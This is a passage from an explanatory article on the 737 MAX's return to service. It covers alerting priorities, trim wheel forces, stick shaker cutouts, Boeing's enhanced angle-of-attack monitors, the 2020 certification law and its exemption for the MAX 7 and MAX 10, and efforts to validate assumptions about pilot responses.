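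The board was less satisfied with how the alerts fit together. When AOA DISAGREE or IAS DISAGREE appears, the crew must turn to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which begins with steps they must carry out immediately from memory. Current alerting rules reserve red warnings for problems that need immediate action, yet both messages are amber. The same vane can also trigger ALT DISAGREE, an amber message that calls for the crew to check their altimeter settings, and nothing in the cockpit ranks these messages.

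The board asked Boeing to give the speed and AOA alerts suitable priority, and left the item open when the MAX returned to service. It suggested a single checklist with all the relevant alerts in its title, like the 747's, but accepted separate checklists because it judged that better-trained pilots would manage them. It also left open whether to add a step to the checklist for inoperative stabilizer trim, telling pilots to disconnect the autothrottle. That reminder would help a crew whose stabilizer was stuck nose-down with the engines at takeoff thrust.

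According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the FAA's order also required airlines to train pilots on MCAS, including simulator sessions on responding to its failures. FlightGlobal reported that pilots had to complete the new training before flying the recertified aircraft. The FAA's training board had agreed that computer-based lessons were appropriate for the redesigned MCAS itself, but it added a one-time session in a full flight simulator and special emphasis on trim.

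One session is useful practice, but skills fade and new pilots keep arriving. The advisory board could not verify how airlines around the world train their pilots, so it declined to judge what a qualified crew anywhere could be expected to do. It also said that reliable aircraft give today's pilots few chances to deal with surprises, and it recommended training in decision-making and adaptability as well as specific skills. This concern is close to Langewiesche's worry about airmanship, but the board did not judge the crews as he did.

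### The trim wheel, the stick shaker and a third source of data

The trim wheel received less scrutiny than its part in the crash of flight 302 deserved. The board could not test it because the wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the real aircraft. Boeing's data showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational range. US rules set no numerical limit on this force and require only that pilots can fly the aircraft without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

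The FAA board first recommended that the agency evaluate the forces needed to turn the trim wheel in a full flight simulator. It later closed the item after accepting a Boeing report that concluded no exceptional strength was necessary. That conclusion may satisfy the rule, but the accepted forces are about as high as the 42 to 53 pounds Boeing had calculated for flight 302, where the first officer could not turn the wheel enough to help. The redesigned MCAS makes it much less likely that a crew will need the wheel after a sensor fault, but it does not help a crew whose trim motor has jammed on and run the stabilizer far nose-down before they cut the power.

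Boeing also kept the cutout switches as they were. The board saw no purpose in restoring the NG's separate switches, since no current procedure would use them, and warned that a pilot who improvised with them could make matters worse. This argument is stronger than it was in 2018 because the new software prevents MCAS from restarting repeatedly. Peter Lemme's proposal to disable only the automatic trim would have been most useful when MCAS kept restarting.

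Regulators disagreed about whether pilots should be allowed to silence a false stick shaker. A false warning can last for the rest of the flight, and the captain of flight 043 could hardly make himself heard over one. Before 2020, pilots had no approved way to stop it. They could have pulled a circuit breaker, but a pilot who disabled the wrong warning could then stall without one. The advisory board proposed evaluating whether a false shaker interfered with safe flying, and considered pulling the breaker appropriate only if it did. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, concluded that the noise and vibration did interfere. It and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) let crews pull the breaker, and Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) reports that Canada also required a proper switch.

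EASA carried out its own design review, summarized in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). It accepted the two-vane software for the return to service but pressed for a third source of AOA data. A computer can detect that two vanes disagree, but it can't determine which one is wrong without a third source to compare them with.

Boeing added software instead of a third angle-of-attack (AOA) vane. Its enhanced AOA system has five monitors that check whether each vane is behaving as expected at that moment. As the nose rises at takeoff, for example, the reading should jump briefly to a high value, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A bird strike may send a vane's reading very high and cut off its heating current at the same time. If a vane fails one of these tests, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and shows the pilots an AOA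 FAIL message that identifies the faulty vane as left or right.

The last of those patterns closely resembles what happened on flight 302. The vane on flight 610 gave wrong readings from the start and should have failed the test for a reading near zero.

| After one vane fails high | Original MAX | After the 2020 changes | With the enhanced AOA system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Repeated nose-down commands | Switches off | Ignores the faulty vane or switches off |
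| Stick shaker | Runs continuously | Runs continuously, though some regulators allow pilots to pull the breaker | Stays silent if a monitor catches the fault, and has an off switch if none does |
| Speed and altitude | Wrong on one side | Wrong on one side | Protected if a monitor catches the fault |
| Message about the vane | None on most aircraft | AOA DISAGREE, without identifying the vane | AOA FAIL, left or right |

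The 2020 changes dealt with the stabilizer but left most of the confusion in the cockpit. The enhanced system is the first change to address the source of that confusion. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack failure they found. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of vane failure recorded so far, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. The off switch is for faults the monitors miss.

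### The 2020 law and the exemption

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It strengthened the requirements for safety assessments and human-factors evaluations, and it required an airliner's alerting system to distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help the crew decide which problem to deal with first. The older 737 cockpit, which the MAX largely inherited, does not do this the way newer Boeing airliners do.

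The law gave manufacturers two years, after which the FAA could not certify a design without such a system. The smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, and the largest, the MAX 10, were still awaiting certification. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* recounts that Congress waived the deadline for both in December 2022 and in return required safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

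The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the amended law now applies the alerting standard only to aircraft whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which excludes both MAX models. Every MAX must instead have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. The deadlines are counted from the certification of the MAX 10.

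That certification took years longer than Boeing had planned. Airlines had expected the MAX 10 in 2020 or 2021, and *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) attributes the delay to the two crashes, the overhaul of certification and a problem with the engine anti-ice system. The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 after requiring changes to its flight control software, crew alerts and anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. That is true of the law as amended, but the aircraft was not certified to the alerting standard that Congress first wrote.

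The approval of the MAX 10 fixed the dates for the rest of the fleet:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 10 with the enhanced AOA system and the off switches |
| 20 October 2027 | The FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX whose design lacks them |
| 20 October 2029 | Nobody may operate a MAX without them |

In late 2026 the retrofit is only beginning. The FAA still has to certify the changes for the other MAX models, and Boeing then has to give airlines installation instructions. Boeing plans to make the system standard on new aircraft and offer it for those already in service. Airlines have almost three years to finish, and until they do, many passengers will fly on aircraft with the 2020 software and the old alerts. The FAA plans to monitor the work only on US-registered aircraft, so the pace elsewhere will depend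 partly on other regulators.

Critics of the waiver object that Congress wrote the alerting standard because of the MAX and then excused the MAX from it. Under the exemption, MAX pilots still get no help in prioritizing several amber messages, a problem the advisory board listed as open. The enhanced AOA system prevents one known cause of simultaneous messages, but another fault could also trigger them.

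Boeing argued that pilots move between MAX models and would be safer with the same alerts in all of them. This is a serious concern for an airline that flies several versions, but the same argument would justify never modernizing the 737. A better argument is that the amended law protects the whole fleet against the failure that started both accidents. Enforcing the original deadline would have put new alerts on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 but left the MAX 8, the model that crashed twice, unchanged. Amending the law was probably a good trade for dealing with the known danger, but it leaves a weaker defense against faults that nobody has foreseen.

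The FAA also changed its supervision of Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft on its behalf. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years, and it later let the company issue MAX certificates again after a safety review.

### The assumptions about pilots

The 2020 law still lets manufacturers make assumptions about the crew when they rate the severity of a failure, but it ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA rely on. The review had to account for two things that Boeing's assessment of MCAS had left out: how long pilots take to respond when a failure triggers several conflicting alerts, and how pilots' training and ability differ around the world.

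The industry reached a similar conclusion. For *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) assembled human-factors specialists from aircraft and avionics manufacturers, who reviewed twelve documents on the MAX and made 15 recommendations. The first is for a method of validating, recording and tracing assumptions about how crews behave. The group found that manufacturers had guidance to identify the effects of a failure on the crew, but none on how to check their assumptions about crew behavior.

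The proposed method would use a representative set of pilots to assess recognition, response time, workload and error. Manufacturers would test each assumption alone and in combination with other cockpit systems, including parts of the aircraft that the new design left unchanged. Under that standard, Boeing could not have relied on a simulator test that moved the stabilizer without the stick shaker and the other alerts. The group wanted more checking where the crew's task was critical or the design was novel, and MCAS would have met both criteria.

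GAMA wanted the industry to develop this method. Manufacturers have the simulators, test pilots and design data, but a reader may fairly question letting them write the test for their own assumptions. Regulators would still need to decide whether a given test was good enough, and they had begun to write their own guidance. In 2022, EASA published a memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments and, in November, proposed changes to its guidance on cockpit design. The FAA issued draft guidance on system safety that December and revised the underlying rules in 2024.

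The NTSB's seven recommendations of September 2019 provide another measure of progress. They asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts a failure can produce, and improve the design where necessary
- require the same of other US-certified airliners
- encourage foreign regulators to do likewise
- develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots' responses
- write those tools into its rules and guidance
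- develop standards for systems that help crews diagnose a failure
- require such systems on airliners

Progress has been clearest on the MAX itself. Boeing produced a new safety analysis of the Speed Trim System in 2020, and the FAA says the changes to the MAX 7 address NTSB recommendations as well as the law. Work on validating assumptions has been slower. Nearly four years after the NTSB asked for tools, the industry group was still recommending that someone create a method. The alerting standard in the 2020 law partly answers the request for diagnostic help, but it covers only designs whose manufacturers applied after the cutoff, so most of the airliners now flying will never have to meet it.

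Arguably, very little has changed if safety assessments still depend on what engineers expect of pilots. The advisory board called Boeing's earlier estimate of how often crews would mismanage trim "optimistic", but added that it may have seemed reasonable before the accidents to people watching the events in a simulator. Competent people can therefore test a mistaken assumption in good faith and still accept it. The board's own pilots found that the old MCAS demanded considerable attention and repeated trimming, even though they knew what was wrong.

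Every airliner design still relies on some assumptions about how pilots will respond, because some failures are too rare or too varied for designers to automate a response to each one. Designers can reduce the number of failures that require a quick and correct response from the crew, and test the remaining cases under realistic conditions. Boeing has done the first for false AOA readings. But if a trim motor jams on, the crew must still recognize the runaway, cut the power in time and, if the stabilizer has moved far, turn a wheel that may take more than 50 pounds of force.
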